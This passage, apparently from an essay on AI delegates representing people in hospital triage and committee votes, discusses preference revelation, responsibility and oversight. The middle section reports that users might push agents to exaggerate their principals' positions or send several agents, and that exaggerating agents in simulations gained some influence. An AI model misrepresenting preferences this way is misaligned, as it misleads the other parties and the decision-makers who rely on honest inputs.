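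If Bob tells his representative everything and Alice tells hers nothing, the plan is 40. Alice wants 80, so she would have been better off with the 50 they would have reached if both had stayed silent, and she has a good reason to speak up. If Bob also wanted 80 and said so, the plan would be 65 without any effort from Alice. Chen and colleagues show that, because explaining oneself takes effort, people reveal more when their preferences conflict and leave the explaining to each other when they agree. A delegate might therefore know least about someone who expected others to speak for their side, and represent that person badly if the others were absent.

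In their model, people can withhold information but not lie. With a simple average, people could gain by lying. If both were honest, the plan would be 55, but Alice could move it to 65 by claiming to want 100. Low and Duys worry that Habermolt's users might push their agents towards extreme positions like this or send several agents. But exaggeration doesn't always work. In the simulated budget discussions by Anthis and colleagues, agents that overstated the numbers their principals wanted had more influence than agents that gave no numbers, but never more than agents that gave accurate ones.

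Exaggerating can also hurt the principal. Someone who trains a delegate to overstate their concern for dependents in order to sway a hospital's vote will get bad advice from it when they have to choose between two patients on their own. A principal who wants to bargain through a delegate should keep the bargaining position separate from the record of their real choices.

### Who answers for a delegate's choice

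Low and Duys accept that learning what someone would prefer is very different from having a mandate to act for them. A delegate also can't explain itself to a patient's family or lose its job over a bad decision, so some person has to answer for what it does.

One reasonable way to divide responsibility is by what each party controlled. The principal answers for the choices they supplied and the kinds of case they handed over. The developer answers for testing the delegate, reporting the results honestly, and making sure it refers cases it wasn't built to handle. The hospital answers for acting on the output. If the delegate ranks patients without children lower because its principal did, the principal can't blame the software. If it confidently ranks a patient whose details lie far outside the survey, the developer is at fault, and so is the hospital if its staff could have noticed.

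Each of the three parties can blame the others for a decision, and some people may want a delegate for that reason. People who flip a coin between two patients may be trying to avoid responsibility for the outcome, as noted in the section on testing, and a delegate could serve the same purpose. To prevent this, the hospital can name one person who must approve each decision and who has the time and authority to reject the delegate's answer. It should also record the facts the delegate received, the model version, the probability the delegate gave, and whether anyone overruled it.

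When delegates vote, each principal is responsible for only one vote among many, and may not know that the delegate has cast it. To address this, a committee can send absent members their delegates' votes before the count and give them a day to change or withdraw those votes. Experience with Habermolt suggests that most members won't respond, so the committee should also decide beforehand whether a vote counts if the member hasn't checked it.
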